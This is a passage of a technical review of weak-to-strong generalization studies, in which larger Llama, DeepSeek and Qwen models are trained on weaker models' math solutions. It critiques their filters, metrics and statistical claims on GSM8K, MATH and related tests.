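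### Preference training on MATH

Yang and colleagues applied the same two preference algorithms as before to the students trained on both sets. They skipped a second round of selection because the data were so inaccurate.

| Teacher | Before preference training | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 14.2% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.8% | 13.4% | 17.0% |

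DPO lowered all three scores here, though it had helped every student on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such declines on MATH to a lack of regularization in DPO's loss. The loss rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected solution, and the gap can widen even as both become less probable. ORPO adds the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred solution, which works against a fall in that solution's probability. ORPO's gains of 5, 9 and 11 problems are each small enough to be due to chance, though it improved all three scores. Without an answer key, it would also have been impossible to use test scores to choose ORPO over DPO.

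The students could solve more problems than their single answers showed. When the students trained on both sets sampled ten answers to each problem, at least one was right on 34% to 40% of the test. Improving their first answers depends on identifying the right sample. The preference pairs relied on a majority of the student's samples to identify it, and on problems this hard the majority is often wrong.

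### Easy and hard problems

The results by difficulty level show where the student improved on its teacher. Llama 2 7B, the teacher, solved 6.98% of the level 1 problems, while the student trained under its supervision solved more than 30%. There are only 43 problems at this level, so the teacher solved 3 and the student at least 13, which is still a convincing lead. Yang and colleagues give no untrained baseline by level, so it is unknown how many of those 13 the student could have solved before training. A model that solves 13.5% of MATH overall before training would probably do much better on the easiest problems.

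At levels 4 and 5, the student trained with ORPO scored higher than the gold-trained one. Yang and colleagues present this as one of their main results and as evidence that a student can learn from a teacher's incorrect solutions. On the full test, however, the three students solved 75, 80 and 85 problems after ORPO, compared with 89 for the gold-trained student, so any student that was ahead on levels 4 and 5 must have been further behind on levels 1 to 3 than it was overall.

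Levels 4 and 5 have 262 problems in total. If both models solve between 5% and 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is 5 to 7 problems, assuming the scores are independent. A lead would need to be about twice that to rule out luck, and it is easy to pick the levels where the student did better after seeing the results. A new set of hard problems would test the claim better. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* used MATH again in 2025, with Llama 3 and DeepSeek students.

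### OlympicArena

For their last experiment, Yang and colleagues used newer models and a harder test. *OlympicArena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,163 problems from 62 olympiad-level competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, geography, astronomy and computer science. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 39.97% of all the problems and 28.67% of the mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues kept the English questions and dropped those that required program code or expert marking, which left 6,020 for training and 313 for testing. Judging by Huang and colleagues' totals, at least 130 of these 6,333 questions must have come with images, which Llama 3, a text-only model, could not read.

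The teacher was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, and the student was Llama 3 70B, which had only been pretrained. Each percentage below corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 313.

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, without examples | 37 | 11.82% |
| Student, with four of the teacher's solutions in the prompt | 27 | 8.63% |
| Student after naive fine-tuning | 39 | 12.46% |
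| Student trained on 746 teacher solutions selected by agreement | 40 | 12.78% |
| Student trained on its own solutions to those 746 questions | 30 | 9.58% |
| Best student after a second round of selection | 41 | 13.10% |
| Student after the full method, with preference training | 49 | 15.65% |

After naive fine-tuning, the student led its teacher by 0.64 points, or two questions. Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a student 3 points worse than its teacher to one 4 points better. The test would need about 10,000 questions, nearly as many as OlympicArena contains, for a true difference of 0.64 points to reach twice its standard error. Training on the 746 selected solutions instead of all 6,020 gained the student only one question. These differences are too small to show that the student passed its teacher or that selection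 raised accuracy, but the second result does suggest that a student can do about as well with an eighth of the data.

Llama 3 70B prompted with four examples did worse than its teacher, a much smaller chat model, and naive fine-tuning raised the student's score by 12 questions, or 3.8 points. In the Llama 2 experiments, naive training had left the student at or below its few-shot score. Here the student's few-shot score reflected little of its ability, and the teacher had already had the chat training that the student lacked. This may also explain why the teacher's selected solutions were better training data than the student's own, the opposite of the usual result on GSM8K.

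The full method reached 15.65%, with ten more correct answers than naive fine-tuning and twelve more than the teacher. Almost all of the gain came from preference training, since the student scored 11.82% just before it, the same as its teacher. By Wang's rule, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors over naive fine-tuning and about 2 over the teacher. If the scores are treated as independent, these fall to 1.1 and 1.4. An improvement is likely, but a second run or a few hundred more questions could easily change its size.

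## Llama 3 and DeepSeek students trained on filtered solutions

Yang and colleagues' filter compared the teacher's answer with the student's, and on competition problems it let through many mistakes that the two models shared. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues tested a filter that uses only the teacher's answers. They kept a question only if the teacher reached the same answer in enough of its attempts. In three of their four experiments, a student trained on the filtered solutions did as well as one trained on gold data. But the filter removed hard questions along with wrong answers, and at its strictest setting one student did no better than its teacher.

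Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on solutions written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DeepSeek 67B on solutions written by DeepSeek 7B Chat. They used the training questions that Yang and colleagues had set aside for their student, 7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH, and the main tests were again GSM8K and MATH-500. Training updated all of the student's weights and went through the data twice in batches of 128, which makes about 110 updates on GSM8K and 94 on MATH, compared with 1,750 and 2,250 in the Llama 2 experiments.

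### Chat models as teachers

Both teachers were existing chat models, while the students had only been pretrained. Shi and colleagues therefore define "weak" by a model's size and potential. By this definition, the teacher is weak because the larger model would beat it after suitable training, even if the teacher does better at the start of the experiment, as Llama 3 8B Instruct did on OlympicArena.

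Meta's post-training of its Llama 3 chat models makes a student's lead over its teacher harder to interpret. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide's *Llama 3* page, Meta used supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several outputs and keeping the best), reinforcement learning and DPO. A student that copies the 8B model's solutions picks up some of the effects of this training, such as setting out every step. Part of its improvement may therefore be ordinary imitation of a better-trained model.

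Shi and colleagues don't report these students' scores without fine-tuning, which would be a useful baseline here. In the Llama 2 experiments on GSM8K, the student scored at least as well with four examples in its prompt as after naive fine-tuning, and the same could be true of these students.

The floors and ceilings for Llama also look low next to Meta's scores, which appear on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3 8B* page. The 8B chat model solved 79.6% of GSM8K and 30.0% of MATH with worked examples in the prompt, while Shi and colleagues measured 74.8% and 23.8%. They also found the model weaker than expected, and added a worked example to the prompt they used to generate its GSM8K solutions. If the true floor on GSM8K were 79.6%, the ceiling of 80.36% would be only 10 problems higher, and the naively trained student would score below its teacher.

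Meta's chat version of the 70B model solved 93.0% and 50.4%, far above the gold-trained ceilings of 80.36% and 33.2%. Meta trained its version much more extensively, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the gold solutions, but it shows that a student at the ceiling still scores far below what the same pretrained model can reach.

### Training on every solution

Naive fine-tuning gave these results.

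| Pair and test | Weak floor | Student after naive fine-tuning | Gold-trained ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.36% | 7.19% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.36% | 62.39% | 75.66% | 51.39% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36.17% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 65.85% |

(The paper's main text gives 18.2% for the Llama student on MATH. That would mean a PGR of about −60%, and only the appendix's 27.2% fits the stated 36.17%.)

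All four students scored above their teachers. The DeepSeek student gained 14 points on GSM8K, or 185 problems, more than any naively trained student gained in the Llama 2 experiments. The Llama student gained about 5 problems on the same test, which could easily be chance. On MATH, the DeepSeek student solved 27 more problems than its teacher, and the Llama student solved 17 more. By Wang's rule for models that take the same test, these leads are about 3.5 and 1.7 standard errors, so DeepSeek's lead is convincing and Llama's is only likely to be real.

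The student of the less accurate teacher gained more on both tests. The simple explanation on GSM8K is that DeepSeek's floor was 27 points below its ceiling, while Llama's was less than 6 points below. On MATH, the two gaps are about the same size, and the gains differ by 2 points, which is too little to need explaining.

### Filtering by self-consistency

The filter works in three steps.

1. The teacher writes ten solutions to each question, choosing its tokens with some randomness so that the solutions differ.
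2. A program finds the commonest final answer and the share of the ten solutions that reach it. This share is the teacher's self-consistency on that question.
3. If the share reaches a set threshold, the question stays in the training set with the teacher's commonest answer. Otherwise it drops out.

Suppose seven of the teacher's ten solutions to the roommates problem give the answer 25, two give 15 and one gives 35. The most common answer has a 70% share, so a threshold of 70% keeps the question and one of 80% discards it, even though 25 is right.

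Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, had already filtered a weak model's labels by entropy, another measure of uncertainty. Consistency, like agreement between two models, is a useful sign of correctness because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Shi and colleagues found that the share of correct answers in the training set rose steadily as the threshold increased.

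The method can't detect a mistake that the teacher makes every time. If the teacher always overlooks the word "twice", all ten solutions end in 15 and the question passes even the strictest filter. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes such cases, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics usually failed a problem and reached nearly the same wrong answer each time. A second model, as in Yang and colleagues' filter, might give a different answer and expose the error, but more samples from the teacher would not.

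The next table gives the student's test accuracy at each threshold, in per cent.

| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.2 | 62.39 | 27.2 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 79.37 | 68.68 | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.51 | 70.96 | 29.8 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 69.74 | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 70.35 | 31.4 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 80.28 | 71.11 | 34.4 | 16.4 |
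| 80% | 80.06 | 69.14 | 33.2 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.13 | 68.38 | 32.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.16 | 67.55 | 22.6 | not reported |

At the best threshold, filtering added 4 to 9 points to the naive score. The PGR rose to 98.56% and 83.33% on GSM8K and to 112.77% and 119.51% on MATH. The two MATH students beat their ceilings by only 6 and 8 problems, so it is fairer to say that the filtered solutions worked as well as gold solutions than that they worked better. On three classification tasks with Qwen models, where the filter used the teacher's probabilities, filtering added at most 1 point.

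Discarding doubtful questions may not account for the whole improvement. Llama 3 8B Instruct solves about three in four GSM8K problems, and at least three of its ten solutions to a question will nearly always share an answer. A threshold of 30% must therefore have kept nearly all of the questions, yet it raised the student's accuracy by 4 points. The filtered set also differs from the naive one in that its answers were chosen by a vote among ten attempts, and a majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. Shi and colleagues also describe removing solutions that lacked a valid answer or proper steps. They don't test a training set with voted answers to all of the questions, which would show how much the voting contributes. On MATH, the 30% threshold left the Llama student's accuracy unchanged, but raising the threshold to 70% added 7 points, so selection clearly mattered there.

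### The loss of hard questions

A teacher's answers are most consistent on questions that are easy for it. On MATH, the average difficulty level of the training questions fell from 3.48 without a filter to 2.66 at the 100% threshold. The share of counting and probability questions also fell, from 10.79% to 4.31%. The average level of MATH-500 is 3.44, so the full training set was about as hard as the test, while the most strictly filtered set was about 0.8 levels easier.

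The table shows why strict thresholds exclude so many questions. It gives the probability that enough of the teacher's ten attempts reach the right answer for a question to pass, assuming that the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success.

| Chance of solving the question in one attempt | Passes at 70% | Passes at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 65% | 3% |
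| 90% | 99% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly always | 90% |

At a threshold of 100%, the filter discards about two thirds of the questions that the teacher solves nine times out of ten. The most common answer to these questions is almost certainly right, so nearly everything discarded is good training data.

This explains why accuracy first rises and then falls as the threshold tightens. Raising the threshold past three or four agreeing solutions out of ten removes many mistakes, because an answer shared by so few is often wrong. Answers shared by eight or nine are usually right, so raising it further removes mostly correct solutions, starting with those to the harder questions. The best threshold depends on the teacher. The Llama student did best on MATH at 70%. The DeepSeek student, whose teacher solved half as many problems, did best at 30% and scored 9 points lower at 90%. On GSM8K, the Llama student's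 scores between 30% and 90% differ by at most 17 problems, so there is no clear peak.

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of difficulty and variety, citing a theory in which a student must also generalise to questions its teacher cannot label confidently. But a strict filter also leaves fewer questions, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many. If a tenth of the 6,000 MATH questions passed, two passes in batches of 128 would give about 10 updates, compared with 94 with all 6,000. The Llama student's drop from 32.6% to 22.6% between the last two thresholds may mean that it had barely trained. Training it on an equally small random sample from the 70% set would separate the two explanations.

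Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, compared filters while keeping the number of examples constant. Their filter is a small neural network that estimates from the teacher's internal activations whether an answer is correct. It is trained on questions with known answers, which can come from a different dataset. In one experiment, it selected 50,000 chess puzzles labeled by a small Qwen model, and these were easier than average. As a control, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew puzzles at random with the same mix of difficulty, so the control puzzles were equally easy but lacked the cleaner labels.

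| Student | Random puzzles | Random puzzles, matched for difficulty | Puzzles chosen by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and slightly lowered the scores of the two larger ones. This fits the idea that a strong student needs hard questions, but the largest loss was 2 points, far less than the Llama student's fall on MATH. The comparison is rough because chess moves come without written steps, but it suggests that a shortage of data is the more likely cause of most of that fall.

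Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested filters on MATH, with 500 training questions per filter. The teacher was Gemma 3 1B. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning to reach the teacher's answers and did not copy its solutions. It solved 45.76% of MATH-500 before training, 42.96% after training on a random selection, 51.08% after training on the learned filter's selection and 51.72% after training with gold answers. It solved 41.32% after training on the questions where the teacher gave its answer the highest probability, and 44.24% after training on those where the teacher stated the most confidence. The drops below 45.76% are small enough to be noise, but neither confidence signal produced a gain. The learned filter's selection, in which about 95% of the answers were right, did almost as well as gold answers. The comparison did not include self-consistency.

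### Relabelling the discarded questions

Shi and colleagues tried to recover the discarded hard questions by relabelling them with the student's own answers. The student trained on filtered solutions wrote new solutions to each question, and a second filter kept the questions on which its answers agreed. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these solutions and the teacher's selected solutions. The best scores were 81.5% on GSM8K and 35.2% on MATH for Llama, and 72.94% and 21.8% for DeepSeek. These scores beat the first stage's best by only 3 to 24 problems, and each is the highest of 13 to 16 combinations of thresholds. For Llama on GSM8K, all 16 combinations improved on the first-stage student they started from, which suggests a real if small benefit. For Llama on MATH, only 4 of 15 did, which contradicts the claim that relabelling helps at every threshold. Without the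 second filter, adding all of the relabelled GSM8K solutions lowered the Llama student's accuracy in three of four tests and left it unchanged in the other. A third round with DeepSeek reached 73.77% on GSM8K and 22.4% on MATH.

### Thresholds chosen on the test

Shi and colleagues found the best thresholds by trying them all, and they leave automatic selection to future work. They describe no separate validation set, and they compare scores on the test questions. The main results therefore depend on correct answers that a real supervisor of a stronger model would not have.

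On MATH, the choice of threshold determines whether the filter helps at all. With Llama's best threshold of 70%, the DeepSeek student would have scored 16.4%, slightly below its naive score of 16.8%. With DeepSeek's best threshold of 30%, the Llama student would have scored 27.2%, the same as its naive score. Using 40% for everything would have improved all four students by 2.6 to 8.6 points, but that value is also easy to pick only in hindsight.

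Shi and colleagues retested the DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH problems, which cuts the standard error from about 1.8 points to 0.6 for a score near 20%. The student trained at the 30% threshold no longer beat the ceiling, as its score fell from 21.2% to 19.96% while the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.12%. The PGR therefore fell from 119.51% to 98.52%. This might be expected, since the 30% threshold was picked for its high score on a small test. The three retested thresholds kept the same order, with scores of 17.58% at 40% and 16.84% at 50%, so the advantage of the loose threshold is probably real.

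The larger test may include problems the student was trained on. Yang and colleagues held back only MATH-500, so about half of the other 4,500 original test problems should be among the student's training questions. Shi and colleagues say the larger test's problems weren't used in training, but they don't explain how they avoided the overlap, and their percentages fit a test of all 5,000 problems. Any overlap would inflate the scores of all the trained models, including the ceiling.

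### Written steps against bare answers

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the student on final answers alone, without the solution steps. The caption names DeepSeek, but the scores for training with steps are those of the Llama pair. The results on GSM8K were as follows.

| | Solutions with steps | Bare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 74.8% | 14.6% |
| Student after naive fine-tuning | 75.2% | 13.64% |
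| Gold-trained ceiling | 80.36% | 30.93% |
| PGR | 7.19% | −5.87% |

On MATH, the PGR fell from 36.17% when the student trained on solutions with steps to −31.8% when it trained on answers alone. The student scored 11.4% in the second case. But the paper's MATH rows repeat the GSM8K floor and ceiling, which don't produce the stated PGR, so the size of the MATH result is uncertain.

The student trained without steps fell below its teacher on both datasets, and Shi and colleagues conclude that written steps are essential for this kind of training. The GSM8K result only weakly supports this conclusion, because the student trained on answers alone was 13 problems behind its teacher and the one trained on steps was 5 ahead, and both differences are within the noise. The DeepSeek pair, whose student gained 14 points with steps, would have given a much clearer test.

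Their explanation is still plausible. A wrong solution usually contains some correct steps. If a teacher solving the cookie problem finds that there are 8 dozen cookies, converts that to 96, and then divides 96 by 16 to get 5, only the last step is wrong, and the student can still learn how to break the problem down. The bare answer "5" contains nothing useful. On this view, the student mainly learns a way of working through problems and supplies much of the arithmetic itself. Shi and colleagues also suggest that steps let the student check which parts are correct. The experiment doesn't test this, and the training loss treats right and wrong steps alike.

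Two other differences could explain the result. The first is the accuracy of the training data. Shi and colleagues call the bare answers "manually constructed" without further detail. If they cut the steps from full solutions, about three quarters of the GSM8K answers would still be right. If the teacher answered without writing out its reasoning, only about one in seven would be right, and the student may have failed because most of its training answers were wrong.

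The second is that a model trained on bare answers learns to reply with a number immediately, without working through the problem. Even a student trained on gold answers scored only 30.93%, 49 points below the student trained on gold solutions with steps. The MATH experiment in *Trust Functions* avoids this difficulty because the student received only the teacher's final answers but wrote its own steps in both training and testing. It gained 5 points with well-chosen answers, so a student can learn from a weaker model's answers without seeing that model's steps.

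## Qwen2.5 students trained on long solutions from small reasoning models

The teachers in the earlier experiments were general chat models or had learned from worked solutions. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used small teachers that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, and tested whether larger students could benefit from training on their solutions. (This is a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who fine-tuned Llama 2 models on GSM8K.) The paper appeared online in May 2025 and at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

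The results depended heavily on the teacher. Training on all the solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher raised a 7B student's score on MATH-500 from 60.2% to 71.2%, but training on a 0.5B teacher's solutions lowered it to 52.0%. Other research on the same 7B model suggests that much of the 11-point gain is due to how the model formats its answers and to test problems that were in its pretraining data.

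### Teachers trained by reinforcement learning

The teachers came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models trained on MATH problems with an algorithm called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several solutions to a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts at the roommates problem reach the correct answer, 25, the average is 0.25, so the two right solutions are 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. This training uses the correct final answers but no gold solutions.

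All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The main teachers had 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and the general 14B and 32B models. None of the students had been through reinforcement learning. The training questions came from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. For each question, the teacher wrote one solution of up to 4,096 tokens, always choosing its most probable next token. Training updated all of the student's weights, with a batch size of 128. The number of passes through the solutions was five according to the main text and ten according to the appendix.

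The teachers' solutions, which Yuan and colleagues call long chains of thought, are long only compared with what the students wrote before. This table gives the average length, in tokens, of the students' answers on the AMC 2023 problems.

| Student | Untrained | Trained on the 1.5B teacher's solutions | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 883 | 1,546 | 1,122 |
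| Qwen2.5 14B | 644 | 1,559 | 1,003 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 600 | 1,374 | 1,121 |

A single answer that ran to the 32,768-token limit would add about 800 tokens to any of these averages, because each covers only 40 problems. That is more than the whole increase for the 7B student. A median would better show whether the typical answer became longer.

The design differs in two ways from the procedure Yang and colleagues used. First, the teachers and the student did not have separate sets of questions. The teachers were trained on MATH problems with the true answers and then wrote the student's training solutions for problems from the same dataset, so they may have been right more often there than on the test. Second, no student was fine-tuned on MATH's gold solutions, so a PGR cannot be calculated.

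### Reasoning gap recovered

In place of the PGR, Yuan and colleagues use the reasoning gap recovered, or RGR. The ceiling is now the same student after reinforcement learning with GRPO:

RGR = (student − weak floor) / (student trained by reinforcement learning − weak floor)

Their best-known result comes from the 7B student and the 1.5B teacher. The teacher solved 59.0% of MATH-500, the student solved 79.0% after training on the teacher's correct solutions, and reinforcement learning brought the student to 80.2%. So

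RGR = (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 20.0 / 21.2 = 94.34%

The abstract reports this as recovering close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning, but that figure depends on an answer key. When trained on all of the solutions, the student scored 71.2% and the RGR was 57.55%.

Like the PGR, the RGR ignores the student's score before training. This makes little difference with the 1.5B teacher, which scored almost the same as the untrained student, but a large difference with the 0.5B teacher, which solved 32.2%. Training on all of the 0.5B teacher's solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, yet the RGR is +41.25%. Measured from the student's starting score, the share recovered is −41%, because this training lowered the score by 8.2 points and reinforcement learning had raised it by 20.

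The RGR also becomes erratic when the floor is close to the ceiling. The 14B teacher was only 8 problems behind the 32B student trained by reinforcement learning, and the 32B student trained on the teacher's solutions beat the teacher by 15, which gives an RGR of 187.5%. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 0.5B teacher scored higher than the ceiling. Its 7B student scored 6 questions lower than the teacher but had an RGR of 85.59%, because the numerator and denominator were both negative. Yuan and colleagues include that value in the average RGR they report for the pair.

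### Results on MATH

The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in per cent. "All solutions" means naive fine-tuning, and "correct only" means training only on solutions whose final answer matched the answer key.

| Student | Teacher | Weak floor | Untrained student | All solutions | Correct only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
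| Math-7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| 14B | 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| 32B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B | 7B | 77.8 | 60.4 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| 32B | 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 |

Every student outscored its teacher. With the 0.5B teacher, however, the student solved 41 fewer problems after naive fine-tuning, a drop of nearly four standard errors. The same pattern appeared with Gemma 2B and Llama 2 70B on GSM8K.

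Training on the 1.5B teacher's solutions, with no selection, raised all three students by 8 to 11 points over their untrained scores, even though the teacher was slightly less accurate than each student was before training. The 7B and 14B teachers were smaller than their students but more accurate, solving about 80% of the test compared with about 60% for the untrained students. After training, the 14B student solved 11 more problems than its 7B teacher and the 32B student solved 19 more, compared with leads of 56 to 61 problems over the 1.5B teacher.

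The size of the student made no visible difference. The three students scored 71.2%, 70.2% and 70.2% after training on all of the 1.5B teacher's solutions. If a larger model were better at ignoring its teacher's mistakes, as Burns and colleagues found on their yes/no tasks, the 32B student should have scored highest. However, the students differ in more than size, since only the smallest specialises in mathematics.

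Removing wrong solutions helped most where they were most common. It added 17.2 points with the 0.5B teacher, 5.8 to 7.8 with the 1.5B teacher, and less than a point with the two larger ones. The "all solutions" column is the relevant one for a supervisor without an answer key. A filter such as self-consistency might recover part of the gain, but Yuan and colleagues leave adaptive filtering to future work.

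The 14B student trained on all of the 7B teacher's solutions scores 80.0% on MATH in one of the paper's tables and 78.8% in another. The published RGR of 78.57% is consistent with the first score, while the second would give an RGR of 36%. The student's scores on three other tests also differ between the tables, so the numbers probably come from separate runs. If so, repeating a run can change a MATH score by 6 problems, which is more than the gap between several of the students and their ceilings. Each model also attempted each problem only once, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, which adds more noise.

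### Comparison with a curated dataset

Yuan and colleagues also trained each student on LIMO, a small set of carefully chosen, high-quality solutions. These students scored 70.4%, 75.6% and 75.4% on MATH-500, from smallest to largest. When trained on the 1.5B teacher's unfiltered solutions instead, the 7B student scored about the same (71.2%), but the other two scored 5 points lower. When trained on only the teacher's correct solutions, the 7B student scored 8.6 points higher than with LIMO, and the other two scored roughly the same.

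Students trained on LIMO can't serve as the gold-trained ceiling, because LIMO's questions are not the ones the teachers answered. The teachers solved MATH problems, the same kind as in the test, which may have given their solutions an advantage. Training also had a maximum length of 4,096 tokens. If that limit applied to LIMO too, the students would have missed the ends of any longer solutions.

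The comparison with reinforcement learning is mainly about training time. Yuan and colleagues report that training the 7B student on the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions took a twenty-fifth of the time and raised the average score over five tests by a relative 2.92%, to 50.76% from 49.32%. The student trained by reinforcement learning was ahead by 6 problems on MATH-500 and 21 on OlympiadBench, the two largest tests. It fell behind on the three smaller tests, where each question counts for more in the average. A question on the 40-problem AMC test counts 12.5 times as much as one on MATH-500. The time comparison appears to cover only the student's training and not the teacher's earlier reinforcement learning, though this takes much less compute for a small model.

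### Results on the other tests

OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, Minerva contains undergraduate science and mathematics questions from MIT courses, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The 7B student scored as follows, in per cent.

| Test | Questions | Untrained | 0.5B teacher, all solutions | 1.5B teacher, all solutions | 1.5B teacher, correct only |
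|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| Minerva | 272 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 37.5 | 39.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 |

The untrained student's GPQA score is probably an unreliable baseline. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, or about 50 correct answers, but the student got only 28. Lack of knowledge can hardly explain a score that far below chance, so the student probably often failed to give its answer in a form the grading program accepted. Training on almost any orderly solutions would fix this. That would explain why even the 0.5B teacher, which lowered the student's scores on the three competition tests, doubled its scores on Minerva and GPQA.

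Results from the larger students, which had no such trouble with GPQA, support this reading. After training on the 1.5B teacher's solutions, the 14B student answered three more GPQA questions correctly and the 32B student answered one fewer. The 7B student's 18-point gain probably came from fixing its answer format, and there is no sign that mathematical solutions taught any of the students to reason better about science.

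The AMC results are weak evidence because the test has only 40 problems. Yuan and colleagues point out that the 7B student trained on correct solutions beat its ceiling, the student trained by reinforcement learning, with an RGR of 116.67%. That is a difference of two problems, since the first student solved 25 and the second solved 23.

### Reasoning-trained and ordinary teachers

Yuan and colleagues compared reasoning teachers, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, with ordinary pretrained models of the same sizes. The 7B student scored 71.2% on MATH-500 after training on solutions from a 1.5B reasoning teacher, and 67.2% after training on solutions from an ordinary 32B teacher. Varying the size of the ordinary teacher from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy.

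The advantage on MATH is 20 problems, or about two standard errors. It is clearer on Minerva, with about 25 more correct answers out of 272. The results are convincing evidence that a larger teacher is not always better, since the ordinary teacher had 21 times as many parameters but produced the worse student.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two teachers did about equally well on MATH-500, at 59.0% and 60.4%, and the ordinary teacher did better on the other mathematics tests. But accuracy on the training questions matters more for the student, and those figures are missing. The reasoning-trained teacher had practised on MATH problems and may have answered a much higher share of the training questions correctly. Training on equal numbers of solutions from each teacher, all of them correct, would show whether the remaining difference comes from how the solutions are written.

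The ordinary teacher's solutions raised the student from 60.2% to 67.2%, so 7 of the 11 points gained with the 1.5B teacher did not require a reasoning-trained teacher. Those points may not have required a teacher at all. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B learned more from its own solutions than from those of Gemma 2B or Llama 2 7B, but the Qwen2.5 experiments did not include a student trained on its own solutions.

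The teachers and students also belong to the same model family, which probably makes copying easier. Models from one developer tend to be trained on similar data, so a teacher's writing style may resemble text the student was trained on. A human supervisor would not have this advantage. The abstract mentions tests across diverse model architectures, but the results are for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

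### Gains from larger teachers

With reasoning-trained teachers, the student improved as the teacher grew, but the gains levelled off. The 32B student's MATH-500 score rose 11.4 points when the teacher grew from 1.5B to 7B, and only 0.4 more when it grew to 32B. The last student score in this table (marked with an asterisk) is derived from those two differences.

| Teacher | Weak floor | 32B student, all solutions | Student's lead |
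|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 59.0% | 70.2% | 11.2 points |
| 7B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 3.8 points |
| 14B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 3.0 points |
| 32B | 82.2% | 82.0%* | −0.2 points |

Yuan and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from larger teachers, and recommend weaker teachers as a better trade-off. But the teachers' own scores flatten in the same way, rising by almost 19 points between 1.5B and 7B and by 4.4 between 7B and 32B. The student's accuracy follows the teacher's quite closely, so the table gives no reason to think that a much better teacher would fail to improve the student. In the last row, the teacher is the student's own model after reinforcement learning, and training on its solutions brought the student to the same score.

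### Wrong solutions

In another experiment, the students trained only on solutions with wrong final answers. The 7B student with the 1.5B teacher averaged 43.8% over the five tests, compared with 45.6% after training on all the solutions, 50.8% after training on the correct ones and 30.7% untrained. On MATH-500 it scored 70.2%, ten points above its untrained score. Yuan and colleagues conclude that correctness is not essential, and the result does show that most of the gain from training on all the solutions remains when every final answer is wrong. Correctness still made a large difference, since the student solved 44 more MATH problems after training on correct solutions than after training on wrong ones. A wrong solution can contain many sound steps, and it can also teach a student to finish its answer and put the result in a box, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes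 from better reasoning and how much from better presentation.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard these are to tell apart. The model must count the sequences of up to ten sets, drawn from the numbers 1 to 10, in which each set contains the one before it, and give the last digit of the total. In a sequence of n sets, each of the ten numbers can first appear in any of the n sets or never appear, which gives n + 1 choices per number and (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences. The total is therefore 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, which ends in 5.

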